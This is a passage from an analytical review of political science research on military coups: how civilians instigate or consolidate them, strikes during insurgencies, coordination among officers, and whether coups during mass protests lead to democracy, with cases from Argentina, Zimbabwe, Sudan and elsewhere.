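Kinney's cases show that civilians have recruited soldiers, but not how common this is. The political scientist Salah Ben Hammou collected data on civilian involvement in every successful military coup since 1950, using the same seven-day test of success as Powell and Thyne. The Baker Institute's *Civilian Support for Military Coups Isn’t a Bug — It’s a Feature* (2024) reports his finding that 189 of the 242 coups, or 78%, had some kind of civilian support. In most of the other 53, junta members removed their own military ruler in countries where soldiers already dominated politics. Nearly every successful coup in the past two decades has had civilian backing.

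Ben Hammou divides this support into instigation, which is civilian action before a coup to help bring it about, and consolidation, which is civilian action during or after a coup that helps it last. Instigation can be public, like the demonstrations for military intervention that Bolsonaro's supporters held in Brazil, or secret. In September 2024, Benin's authorities detained a former sports minister and a businessman who had allegedly tried to bribe members of the security forces to join a coup. Political parties built secret cells in the armed forces before the coups in Bolivia in 1952, Iraq in 1963, Afghanistan in 1978 and Sudan in 1989, and later gave the signal to act.

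Civilians can help consolidate a coup by fighting alongside the soldiers, marching in support of them or taking posts in the new government. After officers overthrew Niger's elected president in July 2023, a coalition of civil society groups called M62 brought its members into the streets, and the crowds were larger than those at earlier protests for the president's return. When West African governments threatened to reverse the coup by force, thousands of people enlisted in a militia to defend the new rulers.

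In *The Varieties of Civilian Praetorianism* ("praetorianism" means military interference in politics), Ben Hammou (2024) argues that the role civilians play in a coup depends on what they have to offer. Those close to political power tend to instigate coups, because they know senior officers and can plot with them. Those with strong social ties, through a party or movement with many members, tend to consolidate coups, because they can mobilize supporters and neutralize opponents.

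He illustrates this with three coups in Sudan:

| Coup | Civilians involved | What they had | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Prime Minister Abdalla Khalil | Contacts in the elite | Instigated it |
| 1969 | Communist Party | Social ties | Consolidated it |
| 1989 | National Islamic Front | Political access and social influence | Instigated and consolidated it |

Comparing coups within one country removes some rival explanations, but three coups chosen to illustrate an argument can't show how often it is right. Secret party cells also complicate the argument, because a party outside government can place its own members in the officer corps, as Hawrani did at Homs, and so gain the access that an insider gets from his position.

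The total of 189, or 78% of successful coups, combines instigation with consolidation, so it includes coups whose supporters may not have known that one was coming. Someone who learns that the president is under arrest and goes out to cheer has supported the coup but did nothing to cause it. Instigation is also broader than invitation, since it covers bribery and joint plotting as well as requests. The 78% figure is therefore not the share of successful coups that civilians invited.

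The figure also leaves out failed coups, as Ben Hammou acknowledges, so it can't show whether civilian support helps plotters succeed. Coups in other datasets succeed about half the time, so suppose that 242 coups failed, as many as succeeded. If 189 of the failures had civilian support, the same number as among the successes, coups with and without it would have succeeded equally often. If only 97 of the failures had it, coups with support would have succeeded 66% of the time and those without it 27%.

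Ben Hammou suspects his figures may understate civilian involvement, because some failed plots, including the alleged one in Benin, had civilians behind them. The figures may well understate the number of cases, but the percentage with civilian involvement could still be lower among failed coups. A coup that collapses in an afternoon leaves no time for marches or cabinet appointments, while a successful one has at least a week to attract supporters. Comparing only the support that plotters had before the coup would avoid this problem.

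Few of the coup leaders in Eschenauer-Engler and Herre's data are civilians, but civilians may still instigate coups often, since a politician who recruits a colonel will usually want the colonel to command the troops. That command, however, leaves the colonel in a strong position once the coup is over.

### Strikes, business owners and officers

The civilians who encourage a coup may oppose the people protesting. Gläßel, González and Scharpf (2020), in *Grist to the mill of subversion*, argue that workers' strikes during an insurgency can unite army officers with business owners, who then support a coup against both the government and the strikers. About a quarter of all coup attempts happen during insurgencies, in which rebels too weak for open battle use hit-and-run attacks and try to win over the population.

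Officers trained to fight such rebels see protest the same way. They learn from their manuals that the decisive contest is for public support and that rebels infiltrate unions and student groups to win it. They may therefore take a peaceful strike or demonstration as evidence that the enemy is gaining support, whether or not any rebels were involved. Guerrilla attacks worry them less, because they know how to fight armed opponents and because counterinsurgency experts often interpret a rise in violence as a sign that the enemy is losing popular support. If the government tries to calm protesters with concessions, some officers will conclude that it is giving in to the rebels.

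Strikes and demonstrations can thus both make officers more inclined to attempt a coup. But plotters know that other officers may disagree with them, so they look for a powerful ally outside the army. Strikes provide one in business owners, because strikes cost them money, whereas demonstrations by students and dissidents rarely stop a factory. Unions are organized enough to sustain a long strike, and owners fear that if the government gives in, unions will be stronger in every later dispute.

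The insurgency also brings the two groups together. Officers take on civilian work such as running power and water supplies, and they meet business representatives to keep the economy going during security operations. These meetings allow each side to find out what the other thinks of the government. In Gläßel and colleagues' theory, each type of resistance has the following effects:

| Resistance during an insurgency | Makes officers want a coup | Brings them business support | Expected effect on coup risk |
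|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | Yes | Yes | Increase |
| Demonstrations | Yes | No | No increase |
| Riots and guerrilla attacks | No | No | No increase |

The main example is Argentina in 1976. Two left-wing guerrilla groups, the People's Revolutionary Army and the Montoneros, had been carrying out bombings, kidnappings and assassinations since the early 1970s. In early 1975 President Isabel Martínez de Perón gave the army wide powers to destroy them, and an operation in the province of Tucumán grew into a national campaign. General strikes and student protests also spread that year, amid high inflation.

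The unions were protesting over wages and working conditions, and it remains unclear how much the guerrillas influenced them. After years of French training and exposure to American security doctrine, many officers believed a communist takeover was in progress. The army commander, Jorge Videla, spoke of "industrial guerrillas" who could damage the country's productive capacity. Business owners were less concerned about subversion but feared that concessions to the unions would ruin them.

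During 1975 officers and businessmen met regularly in the offices of Jaime Perriaux, a director of Citroën. José Martínez de Hoz, the president of the Argentine Economic Council, attended and later became the military government's economy minister. The participants agreed on the make-up and aims of a future government, including the repression of supposed Marxists in factory unions. By the end of the year, leading officers knew they had the support of the country's economic elite. The officers seized power on 24 March 1976.

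Venezuela in the 1960s had a similar insurgency but no similar coup. There too, two communist groups fought in the towns and countryside, the army had a history of coups, and American instructors had trained its officers in counterinsurgency. Large and sometimes violent student protests alarmed the officers. But when the rebels called for strikes, workers ignored them, because most unions supported the democratic parties. Business owners suffered little and did not lobby for a coup. Soldiers who revolted between 1959 and 1962 had no powerful civilian ally and failed to win over the main garrisons in Caracas and Maracay.

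The comparison supports the theory, but strikes were not the only difference between the two countries. Venezuela's government had improved conditions in the armed forces, and most soldiers were at least passively loyal to it, so they may have wanted a coup less than Argentine soldiers did. Argentina also had a weaker government and a worsening economy, which could have turned both workers and officers against the president.

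Gläßel and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds more widely by examining 146 counterinsurgencies between 1950 and 2005. Their main analysis covers 1,056 country-years in 70 countries and controls for factors including economic growth, military spending per soldier, democracy and the distance of the fighting from the capital. Strikes were associated with a higher risk of a coup attempt in every version of the analysis. In one version, the odds of a coup attempt were about 2.7 times as high in a year with at least one strike as in a year with none.

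They also calculated the risk for an autocracy with fairly low military spending that was fighting one insurgency. Its chance of a coup attempt in a given year was 6.7% with no strikes (95% confidence interval 3.7% to 11.0%) and 46.2% with five, though the second estimate is very imprecise (13.4% to 81.3%). The same model implies a risk of about 11% with one strike.

Demonstrations, riots and guerrilla attacks had no statistically significant effect at the usual 5% level, although one measure of guerrilla attacks came close. Outside insurgencies, every type of protest was associated with a modestly higher risk of a coup, and the researchers could not distinguish the effect of strikes from that of the others. This fits their argument that officers must fear subversion before a strike can unite them with business owners. It also helps reconcile their findings with Johnson and Thyne's evidence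 that peaceful protest in general encourages coups. Gläßel and colleagues suggest that strikes might lead to coups without an insurgency where the army owns businesses, as in Egypt, but they did not test this.

Because the data are yearly, some strikes could have been responses to a coup. The researchers checked this against weekly records of protest around coup attempts from 1990 to 2017. Strikes increased in the weeks before an attempt and stayed low afterwards, so coups probably weren't causing the strikes. Demonstrations more often came after the attempt.

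The worldwide data show that strikes precede coups during insurgencies, but they do not record whether business owners supported the plotters. A long strike might also encourage officers by paralysing the government or by showing them how weak it is. If protest encouraged coups only by showing weakness, however, large demonstrations during insurgencies should also have raised the risk of a coup, and they did not do so reliably. The evidence for an alliance with business comes from Argentina, where there is a record of the meetings.

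Some strikers want to bring down the government, as the truck owners who struck against Salvador Allende in Chile did. The Argentine unions had a different aim, and the coup was directed against them. Military governments of this kind have often banned unions, cut labour costs and arrested organizers, which benefited the business owners who backed them. A dataset that records only that a protest was followed by a coup would not distinguish Argentina in 1976 from a country where the army removed a president because the crowd had demanded it.

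## Coups decided inside the army

The Argentine officers of 1976 spent months meeting with businessmen before they seized power. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, thinks civilians like these usually matter much less than other soldiers do. In a 2014 article about a coup attempt in Lesotho, Singh called the dynamics of a coup "almost entirely internal to the military". He thinks public opinion has little effect on whether officers attempt a coup or whether they succeed.

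### Joining the winning side

Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed for *Seizing Power* (2014) said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took in a coup, according to Danny Orbach's review of the book, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017). They looked for the side that was likely to win, to protect themselves and the soldiers under them. Singh rejects the common view that a coup is a kind of election, won by whichever side has more support. Singh also rejects the view that it is a battle, won by the stronger or more skilful side, because the two sides belong to the same army and hope to govern the country afterwards. They therefore avoid heavy fighting, and the losers usually surrender or flee.

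Singh therefore describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others do. He uses the "battle of the sexes", a standard game in which two players prefer different outcomes but would both rather agree than end up on opposite sides.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a colonel who likes the president gains 3 if he and the rest of the army back the president, 2 if they all back the plotters, and nothing if he ends up on the opposite side from everyone else. If he thinks the others will join the plotters with probability p, he can expect 2p from joining and 3(1 − p) from staying loyal, so he joins when p is above 60%. A colonel who dislikes the president has the opposite preferences and joins when p is above 40%. Their politics lead them to different choices only when p is between 40% and 60%. If a radio announcement convinces both that there is an 80% chance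 the army will join the coup, both will join.

This is why plotters try to capture the main broadcasting station. Singh advises them to spend little time on air explaining their grievances and instead claim that the whole army is already with them. If enough officers believe the claim, it comes true. Generals have an advantage over captains because they have more influence over what other officers believe, and Singh finds that coups led by senior officers succeed more often.

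Singh applies the same reasoning to the failed Soviet coup of 1991, which Boleslavsky and colleagues think mass protest helped to defeat. In his account, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance, but Yeltsin's camp spread false reports that soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters became convinced that their troops would disobey and called off an attack on the parliament.

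Casper and Tyson, like Singh, treat a coup as a coordination problem. In their account officers learn from the protesters, while in Singh's they learn mainly from the plotters and from one another. Both accounts could apply to the same coup at different stages, since a protest could persuade a few officers to begin and a broadcast could then persuade the rest to go along.

### Interviews in Ghana and worldwide statistics

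Singh spent 300 hours talking to participants in ten Ghanaian coup attempts. He found that conspirators gave very little thought to how the public would react. Most believed their cause was just and assumed that everyone except a few special interests would support them. In *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), he writes that West African plotters told him they had weighed domestic conditions, above all military ones.

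Plotters who take popular support for granted are still making an assumption about the public. But if they always expect support, that assumption can't explain why they act when they do.

Singh also analyzed 471 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000. Few countries have polls going back that far, so he used economic growth and type of government as stand-ins for public opinion, reasoning that people are happier in good times and that democracies have more legitimacy. Neither was related to the likelihood of a coup attempt, and coups were no less likely to succeed against governments that should have been popular by these measures. Attempts were more common in presidential election years, which Singh takes as a sign that plotters were trying to thwart voters.

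He has an explanation for the cheering crowds that often greet a coup. Most attempts are over before civilians can organize against them. If the coup succeeds, the old government's opponents celebrate, and opportunists join them to win favor with the new rulers. The old government's supporters stay home out of fear. Observers see a happy crowd and conclude that public support encouraged the plotters.

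Ben Hammou's count of civilian support includes crowds of this kind. Approval after a coup can also come from people who never wanted the army to govern. In Mali, most people opposed military rule, yet 64% of those surveyed were satisfied that the coup had succeeded.

### Weak stand-ins for public opinion

An economy can grow quickly under a president whom people in the capital hate, so the absence of a link between growth and coups is weak evidence about public opinion. Gerling (2017), in *Riots and the Window of Opportunity for Coup Plotters*, did find a link in 39 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1990 to 2007. An extra percentage point of growth was associated with a risk of a coup attempt about 0.8 percentage points lower, in a sample where 5.6% of country-years had an attempt. More democratic countries also had a lower risk. But fear of a coup can itself damage growth, and when Gerling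 tried to allow for this, her estimate for growth became too imprecise to be useful.

In 2014 Singh reported no relationship between regime type and coups, but in 2022 he wrote that coups are likelier under regimes that are neither highly democratic nor highly authoritarian, as well as in poor countries and those with a recent history of successful coups. The two findings are compatible, because if firm democracies and firm dictatorships both have few coups, comparing democracies with all other regimes could show no difference. Singh says nobody knows why the regimes in the middle are vulnerable, though low legitimacy is one possibility, which would give public opinion a larger role than he allowed in 2014.

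Singh's statistics also measure opinion rather than protest, and protest could still work as a signal to officers who don't care what citizens want. The interviews are better evidence against this idea, since the plotters emphasized conditions in the army, but they come only from Ghana. Some of the Ghanaian plotters were trying to overthrow military governments. Most of the successful coups without civilian support in Ben Hammou's data were also against military governments, so civilians may have mattered unusually little in Ghana.

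Orbach thinks Singh is wrong to dismiss ideology and civilians. He describes the February 1936 rebellion in Tokyo, in which junior officers occupied the city center. Senior generals were divided at first, and some undecided officers considered joining. Then the emperor ordered the army to suppress the revolt and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it himself, and support for the rebels collapsed. The order settled which side would win, as Singh's theory requires, but only because officers considered the emperor divine.

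In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz similarly objects that plotters may find it easier to convince soldiers that they have already won if everyone knows the government is unpopular. In the example of the two colonels, popularity could matter by changing p even if it didn't change the colonels' own preferences.

The failed Turkish coup of 2016 shows how hard these influences are to separate. The plotters captured the state broadcaster and announced their victory, but President Erdoğan reached the nation through an aide's iPhone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach gives the crowds much of the credit for the coup's failure. Singh, interviewed for WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook*, pointed to the announcement. It was anonymous and read out by a newscaster, so nobody knew who was behind the coup. The crowds could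 also have worked as Singh's theory describes, by convincing hesitant soldiers that the plotters were losing.

### A general strike that defeated a coup

The clearest case against Singh comes from before the period his data cover, in March 1920, when soldiers, veterans and right-wing civilians led by Wolfgang Kapp and General Walter von Lüttwitz occupied Berlin. Zunes (2017) writes in *Civil Resistance Against Coups* that almost all of the German military either supported them or stayed neutral. The elected government fled to Stuttgart and called on workers to strike.

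Up to 12 million workers joined the strike. Berlin's gas, water and power supplies failed, the banks refused to fund the new rulers, and the rulers couldn't find secretaries to type their memos. The coup collapsed even though the army had done little to oppose it. The plotters held the government's buildings, but they couldn't govern without the cooperation of civilians.

Zunes finds no similar reversal until the late 1970s, but more than a dozen attempts to reverse a coup since then, some of them unsuccessful. In Burkina Faso in 2015, a popular uprising reversed a coup within days. Large campaigns against the coups in Honduras in 2009 and the Maldives in 2012 failed. These cases are few compared with the hundreds of coup attempts since 1950, and Singh's argument allows for a few exceptions. But fear of a strike or uprising may also have deterred some coups, which would not appear in lists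 of coup attempts.

### Crises that cause both protest and coups

Even if coups regularly follow protests, something else may cause both. Before the January 2022 coup in Burkina Faso, people protested the government's failure to protect them from jihadist attacks. The same attacks had angered soldiers, who complained of too little training and equipment. The soldiers might have rebelled even without the protests.

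An economic crisis can have the same double effect, and so can a constitutional crisis, such as a president refusing to leave office when his term ends. Researchers can't easily measure how angry officers are about ammunition or how illegitimate a president has become.

Protests can also result from a coup or the expectation of one. Gerling points out that people may riot because they expect a coup, since rumors of a plot make the government look weak. Officers can also permit or encourage a protest after starting a coup, as they did in Zimbabwe in 2017.

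### The march in Harare

Robert Mugabe was 93 and had ruled Zimbabwe for 37 years when the army moved against him. The newsletter Africa Confidential reported that General Constantino Chiwenga and Vice-President Emmerson Mnangagwa had led the planning several weeks earlier, and that senior officers had consulted South African and Chinese officials. Mugabe triggered the coup by dismissing Mnangagwa on 6 November.

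By 16 November, soldiers had detained Mugabe and controlled the capital's streets and main television station, according to Crisis Group's *Zimbabwe's Very Peculiar Coup* (2017). Crisis Group thought a transfer of power that looked legitimate might be harder to achieve. The next day the army said it would allow a mass march, which IOL's *'Game is up': Zimbabwe military allows mass march to 'relieve suffering'* (2017) described as an attempt to convince Mugabe that he had lost public support and to make the coup look legitimate.

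Opposition parties and civil society groups endorsed the march, so at least some of the anger at Mugabe was independent of the army. But the war veterans' association organized the march, and its chairman, Chris Mutsvangwa, had joined Chiwenga and Mnangagwa in talks with South African security officials. Business Recorder reported him saying that the marchers could "finish the job which the army started". When demonstrators tried to reach State House on 18 November, soldiers blocked the roads and some marchers sat down in protest, according to Daily Maverick (2017).

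Mugabe resigned soon afterwards. The march may have helped to persuade him, and it may have made the coup easier for other governments to accept. The African Union did not suspend Zimbabwe, though Singh notes that between 2010 and 2022 it suspended every other member whose government fell to a coup except Chad. But the march can't have caused a coup that was already under way. A monthly dataset could easily miss that the coup came first, because it would show a coup and a large, mostly peaceful protest in the capital in the same month, the combination that Johnson and Thyne's findings would lead one to expect.

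### Separating the explanations

The three explanations make different predictions about the timing of a coup, and about what would happen if chance kept a protest small:

| Explanation | What determines when officers act | If chance keeps the protest small |
|---|---|---|
| Protest shows officers that a coup can succeed | The protest | Fewer coup attempts |
| A crisis causes both | The crisis | About as many attempts |
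| Officers permit or encourage protest as cover | Their own plans | About as many attempts, but less acceptance afterwards |

Testing the predictions about timing requires a record of when the plotting began and when the officers decided to act. Participants' own accounts are not enough, as Singh explains in the Democracy Paradox podcast interview *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion*. Some told him convincingly that they had acted because an elected leader had become less democratic, but he then discovered that they had been plotting, or at least considering a coup, years earlier. He typically interviewed people for about six hours and also spoke to others who knew them, but he still couldn't establish their motives.

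Protest may still contribute to a coup that was plotted before it began, since officers may want a coup for years and wait for a crowd to make it possible. Researchers would also need to study plots that never became attempts. Miles Tendi, a scholar of African politics at Oxford, cites a count of 139 reported plots in sub-Saharan Africa between 1956 and 2001, alongside 80 successful coups and 108 failed attempts. Governments may have invented some of the reported plots.

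Gerling also used drought, as Dorsch and Maarek had, to test how chance changes in the size of a protest affect the risk of a coup, but she concentrated on protests in densely populated areas. She estimated that drought in West Africa prolonged urban protest and so raised the risk of a coup attempt by 5.49 percentage points, roughly doubling the average risk. Drought had little effect on urban protest elsewhere in her sample, so the result depends heavily on West Africa. Gerling argues that drought doesn't drive elites to a coup directly, because they have other income and are less exposed to bad harvests, but this is less convincing for privates and junior officers whose relatives farm.

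Her results also give Singh some support. Protest raised the risk of failed coups but had no clear effect on successful ones, so crowds may prompt officers to attempt coups without helping them succeed. But the sample has fewer than 20 country-years with a successful coup, too few to rule out a moderate effect. In a simpler analysis that doesn't use drought, protest was associated with coup attempts in countries that had begun the period under military rule, but not in civilian dictatorships. That would make sense if crowds matter mainly where the army is already divided and involved in politics.

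Coup attempts are rare, which limits every study of this kind. Singh counts an average of 3.7 a year worldwide since the Cold War, or about 110 over three decades. When researchers divide these by type of protest, type of regime and outcome, a few doubtful cases can change the result.

Gerling recommends matching the location and timing of protests to local rainfall instead of comparing whole countries over whole years. A stronger design would use daily records and chance events that change turnout on a particular day, such as a storm during a planned march. It would also compare countries in similar crises, and count soldiers' defections and refusals to obey orders as well as coups. Defections and refusals are more common than coups and would show whether protest affects soldiers at all.

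No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have separated the three explanations in this way. *Uncertain Times* (Grier, Grier and Moncrieff, 2025) instead estimates the causal effect of coups on national income, and finds that a coup reduces income per person by 10% to 12% within five years.

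## Coups carried out in the name of protesters

Officers may stage a coup for their own reasons and still give protesters what they marched for. If citizens want a dictator gone and have no lawful way to remove him, an army that deposes him and then holds a free election has some claim to have acted for them. The strength of that claim depends on what usually happens after such coups and whether the soldiers could have helped in another way.

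### Varol's "democratic coup"

In *The Democratic Coup d'Etat* (2012), which draws on his fieldwork in Egypt and Turkey, the law professor Ozan Varol argues that some coups deserve a favorable judgment. He thinks legal scholars have been wrong to treat every coup as the work of power-hungry officers who want to rule indefinitely. Varol (2012), in *HILJ Symposium*, accepts that all military coups have antidemocratic features, but thinks some promote democracy much more than others. In these coups, the army responds to popular opposition by overthrowing an authoritarian or totalitarian regime, and governs only until free and fair elections are held.

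Varol expects the soldiers to use their time in charge to write their own preferences into the new constitution, through the drafting procedure, the text or the institutions it creates. Anyone who applies his test therefore has to accept some lasting military privilege in exchange for removing a dictator.

Another legal scholar, Richard Albert, holds that coups are inherently undemocratic. In a commentary on Varol's article, Roth (2012) sides with Varol because he puts substance ahead of form. This makes sense where a dictator wrote the constitution that the officers are breaking. But nobody can judge the substance of a coup on the day it happens, because the officers can offer only a promise of elections. Foreign governments must still decide that day whether to deal with the new rulers, and protesters must decide whether to go home.

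Varol's three cases are Turkey in 1960, Portugal in 1974 and Egypt in 2011. Portugal had the best outcome. On 25 April 1974 the Armed Forces Movement, a group of officers, overthrew a 48-year-old dictatorship. *Clouds with silver linings* (Dahl and Gleditsch, 2023) says the officers wanted to end Portugal's colonial wars and reform relations between the army and the government, and that democracy was not one of their original goals. Large crowds celebrated the coup. Some of the officers were aligned with the Communist Party, and many people feared a Marxist dictatorship. In 1975 anti-communist rallies strengthened moderate leaders and shifted the balance of power inside the military, which opened the way to electoral democracy.

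Portugal's coup passes Varol's test because of how it ended, but it is a poor example of officers responding to a crowd. The large crowds came after the coup and helped decide which officers would prevail.

### When coups and mass movements coincide

Dahl and Gleditsch think the Portuguese pattern is general, and that the outcome of a coup depends heavily on whether the public is mobilized. A leader who has just seized power, or survived an attempt to remove him, is in danger. Fewer than 70% of coup leaders are still in power the next year, and fewer than half last two years. Such a leader can purge his rivals and repress the opposition, or promise reform.

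Without mass protests, repression is usually the easier choice for a coup leader. During mass protests, an order to shoot may turn the soldiers against him, while a promise of elections may win him allies. Elections also give him a safer way to leave power. *Popular Mobilization Makes Democracy More Likely After a Coup*, a shorter account of Dahl and Gleditsch's research, notes that one in three leaders who lose power in a coup are imprisoned or killed within a year, compared with one in fifty who lose an election.

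They tested the argument on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2019, using Powell and Thyne's list of coup attempts. They counted the public as mobilized if there was a nonviolent campaign of more than 1,000 people demanding regime change. Their outcome was the yearly change in a country's Polity score, which runs from −10 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). They checked exact dates so that a reform in March could not count as the result of a coup in June.

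Since a coup or campaign may take time to have an effect, they gave each one a weight of 2^(−t/2), where t is the number of years since the event. An event counts in full at first, half as much after two years and a quarter after four. They compared each country with itself over time and controlled for income, economic growth, armed conflict and several other conditions.

Coups and campaigns coincided less often than the famous cases suggest. Only 13% of coup attempts fell in the same calendar year as a campaign, and about 40% within a four-year window of one. These figures exclude smaller protests and those with narrower demands, so some of the other coups may also have coincided with protests.

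The table adds up Dahl and Gleditsch's estimates to give the predicted change in the Polity score when a coup and a campaign happen together, compared with a year that has neither.

| What happens | Countries that are not democracies | All countries |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign, no coup | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| Successful coup, no campaign | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Successful coup and campaign | +1.7 | +0.1 |
| Failed coup, no campaign | 0.0 | 0.0 |
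| Failed coup and campaign | +2.3 | +2.2 |

In countries that are not democracies, a successful coup without a campaign tends to make the regime more autocratic. With a campaign, Dahl and Gleditsch predict a shift toward democracy, somewhat larger than for a campaign alone. The predicted effects build up over four years to a fall of around 2 points after a successful coup without a campaign, and a rise of around 6 after a failed coup with one.

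Failed coups appear to be at least as good for democracy as successful ones, even though they leave the old ruler in office. This is odd if soldiers are supposed to be carrying out the people's wishes. The estimates are too imprecise to establish that failure is better, but they are consistent with the idea that protesters benefit from an open split in the regime, whether or not soldiers take power.

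In the last column, which includes democracies, a successful coup during a campaign cancels nearly all of the improvement that the campaign alone would predict. Some of these coups presumably removed elected governments, which were more democratic to begin with. When Dahl and Gleditsch repeated the analysis with a different measure of democracy, combining a coup with mobilization showed a benefit only when the coup failed.

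### Endgame coups

Koehler and Albrecht (2019), in *Revolutions and the Military*, reach a gloomier conclusion about endgame coups, such as the one that removed Mubarak during the 2011 uprising. They think generals stage these coups to save the regime by sacrificing its leader. Similarly, the elite in Dorsch and Maarek's model replaces a hated ruler before workers can revolt.

Koehler and Albrecht identified 77 uprisings between 1945 and 2014 that were large enough to threaten a regime's survival. To count, an uprising had to draw more than 50,000 people or 3% of the population, last at least a week unless repression or a resignation cut it short, bring together several social groups, and target the ruler of a country that was not a consolidated democracy. Most of the 77 uprisings passed without a coup, but the army staged one in 22 cases and succeeded every time.

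Top commanders led 18 of the 22 coups. Rulers who faced an endgame coup had been in office for 10.5 years on average, twice as long as the targets of other coups, and had had time to protect themselves against their officers. A major or a colonel would struggle to organize a plot against such a ruler in a few days. The top commanders are already meeting in the crisis room, know which units are wavering and can tell the president in person that his rule is over. They also have the most to lose from a revolution. If their troops might refuse to fire on the crowd, removing the president can look like an easy way to protect themselves.

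After an endgame coup, the generals often keep most of the old system, and the conflict resumes. Koehler and Albrecht estimate that the risk of serious unrest was about six times as high as after other coups. The risk of a large move toward autocracy (a fall of at least three points on the Polity scale) was about 2.5 times as high, though that result is significant only at the 10% level. Both estimates depend on very few cases. Of the 17 endgame coups in this part of the analysis, 4 led to serious unrest and 7 to a large move toward autocracy.

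In a separate analysis, the odds of democratization were about eight and a half times as high as usual after a recent uprising without a coup. Most of that increase disappeared when a coup took place during the uprising.

Both pairs of researchers credit protesters with most of the democratic progress but disagree about what soldiers add to it, partly because they count different things. Dahl and Gleditsch include failed coups and much smaller campaigns, and they record any movement on the Polity scale. Koehler and Albrecht include only successful coups, some of which removed leaders who had won elections, such as Thaksin Shinawatra in Thailand in 2006 and Mohamed Morsi in Egypt in 2013. Neither dataset has enough successful coups during mass uprisings to settle the question.

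### Generals and junior officers

The rank and position of the plotters may matter as much as the crowd. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) introduces the Coup Agency and Mechanisms dataset, which records who led each of 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. It classifies a coup as "from the top" if its leaders were officers who already belonged to the political elite, and "from below" if they were officers for whom the army was a job.

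Whether a coup counts as coming from the top or from below depends on more than its leader's rank. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel outside the elite when he led Egypt's 1952 coup, so it counts as a coup from below. Two years later he was still a colonel but sat on the ruling junta, so his move against General Naguib counts as a coup from the top.

Coups from the top succeeded 76.4% of the time and coups from below only 29%. But Albrecht and colleagues found that, among coups against autocracies, a coup from below raised the likelihood of a democratic transition within about two years by 105%, while a coup from the top had no statistically significant effect. Their explanation is that junior officers who win have to break up the ruling group, and the confusion that follows sometimes makes democracy possible, even if the officers aren't democrats themselves. Commanders who belong to the ruling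 group want to rearrange it in their favor or stop reforms that would weaken them.

Albrecht and colleagues attribute the democratizing effect of coups entirely to coups from below, but their main estimates can't establish this. The estimate for coups from the top is also positive, though smaller and less certain, and the difference between the two is well within the margin of error. They found the same pattern when they reran three earlier studies with their new data. Even so, coups from below raised the likelihood of another dictatorship much more than that of a democracy. They made the replacement of one autocratic regime by another about seven times as likely, while coups from the top made it more than ten times as likely.

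The officers most likely to succeed in a coup during a mass uprising are the generals, who have the least reason to want democracy. Burkina Faso in 2014 was an exception. Isaac Zida, the deputy commander of the presidential guard, pushed aside the army's leadership and took power as a popular uprising brought down Blaise Compaoré, and a democratic transition followed within three years. Soldiers in the same guard had taken part in a serious mutiny in 2011, which may have given the later plotters practice.

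### Armies that refuse to fire

An army that wants to help protesters can also decline to repress them and leave the rest to civilians. Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, studied 40 uprisings between 1946 and 2014 in which mostly peaceful protesters had overwhelmed the police and the dictator needed the army to survive. Some armies fired on the protesters, some staged a coup, and others stayed in barracks or openly sided with the opposition without taking power. Their case list gives these totals:

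| What the army did | Cases | Leader gone within a year | Democratic transition within three years | Democracy after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused to repress | 15 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Repressed | 19 | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| Staged a coup | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 of 5 known |

When soldiers refused to repress protesters, rulers lost power almost as often as they did in coups, and democracy followed far more often. If this comparison is fair, it weakens the claim that protesters need soldiers to take power for them.

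The comparison rests on only six coups, and researchers disagree about which events count as coups. Koehler and Albrecht list Venezuela in 1958, Burma in 1988, Romania in 1989 and Mali in 1991 as coups, while Croissant and colleagues class them as repression or refusal. Counting those four as coups would narrow the gap but not close it. Among cases with known outcomes, democracy would then have followed four of nine coups and 11 of 14 refusals. Armies may also have refused to repress protests in countries where democracy was already more likely, as in Czechoslovakia and East Germany in 1989.

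Two African cases show how an army can help enforce an election result by refusing to support a president who defies it. According to Harkness's introduction to *Policy Roundtable*, a collection of essays on armies and mass protest in Africa, Senegal's military warned President Abdoulaye Wade in 2012 that it wouldn't support him if he defied the election results, and he conceded defeat. In Gambia in 2017, Yahya Jammeh tried to stay in office after losing an election. West African governments sent 7,000 troops, the Gambian high command announced that it would not fight them, and Jammeh resigned. The Gambian army played almost no part in the transition that followed.

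Both countries had an elected winner ready to take office, which made it easier for soldiers to stand aside. If protesters have no agreed leader and there has been no recent election, someone still has to govern after the dictator leaves, and the generals are often the only people organized enough to do it at once. Defenders of democratic coups can therefore reasonably say that refusal is not always enough. Harkness calls the soldiers' role a paradox because their help is often necessary to remove an entrenched dictator but then makes lasting democracy less likely.

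### Repression and relapse

Other researchers doubt that even coups against dictators help democracy. In *Are coups good for democracy?* (2016), Derpanopoulos, Frantz and colleagues found that a coup against an autocracy most often leads to another autocracy and to more repression, and that this remained true after the Cold War. Critics say their method might bias the results because it compares each regime only with itself over time. Albrecht and colleagues used the same method as a check and still found that coups from below could open the way to democracy. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, since coups can make democracy more likely and still usually end in dictatorship.

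Sudan shows the risk of judging a coup's outcome too early. Protests against President Omar al-Bashir began in December 2018 after the price of bread tripled, and the army removed him in April 2019. Protesters stayed in the streets, even though soldiers massacred some of them, and forced the generals to share power. Civilians held six of the eleven seats on the new governing council, and the country began preparing for elections. Harkness, writing during that transition, considered Sudan one of the more hopeful of the four countries in the roundtable but warned that another coup was possible.

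In October 2021 General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan overthrew Sudan's transitional government. Ben Hammou (2022), in *When Civilian Protests Facilitate Coups d'Etat*, reports that a few days earlier, former rebel groups and rogue members of the government had organized protests in Khartoum demanding that the army take power. Much larger demonstrations for civilian rule followed, but the officers acted on the smaller protests' demand.

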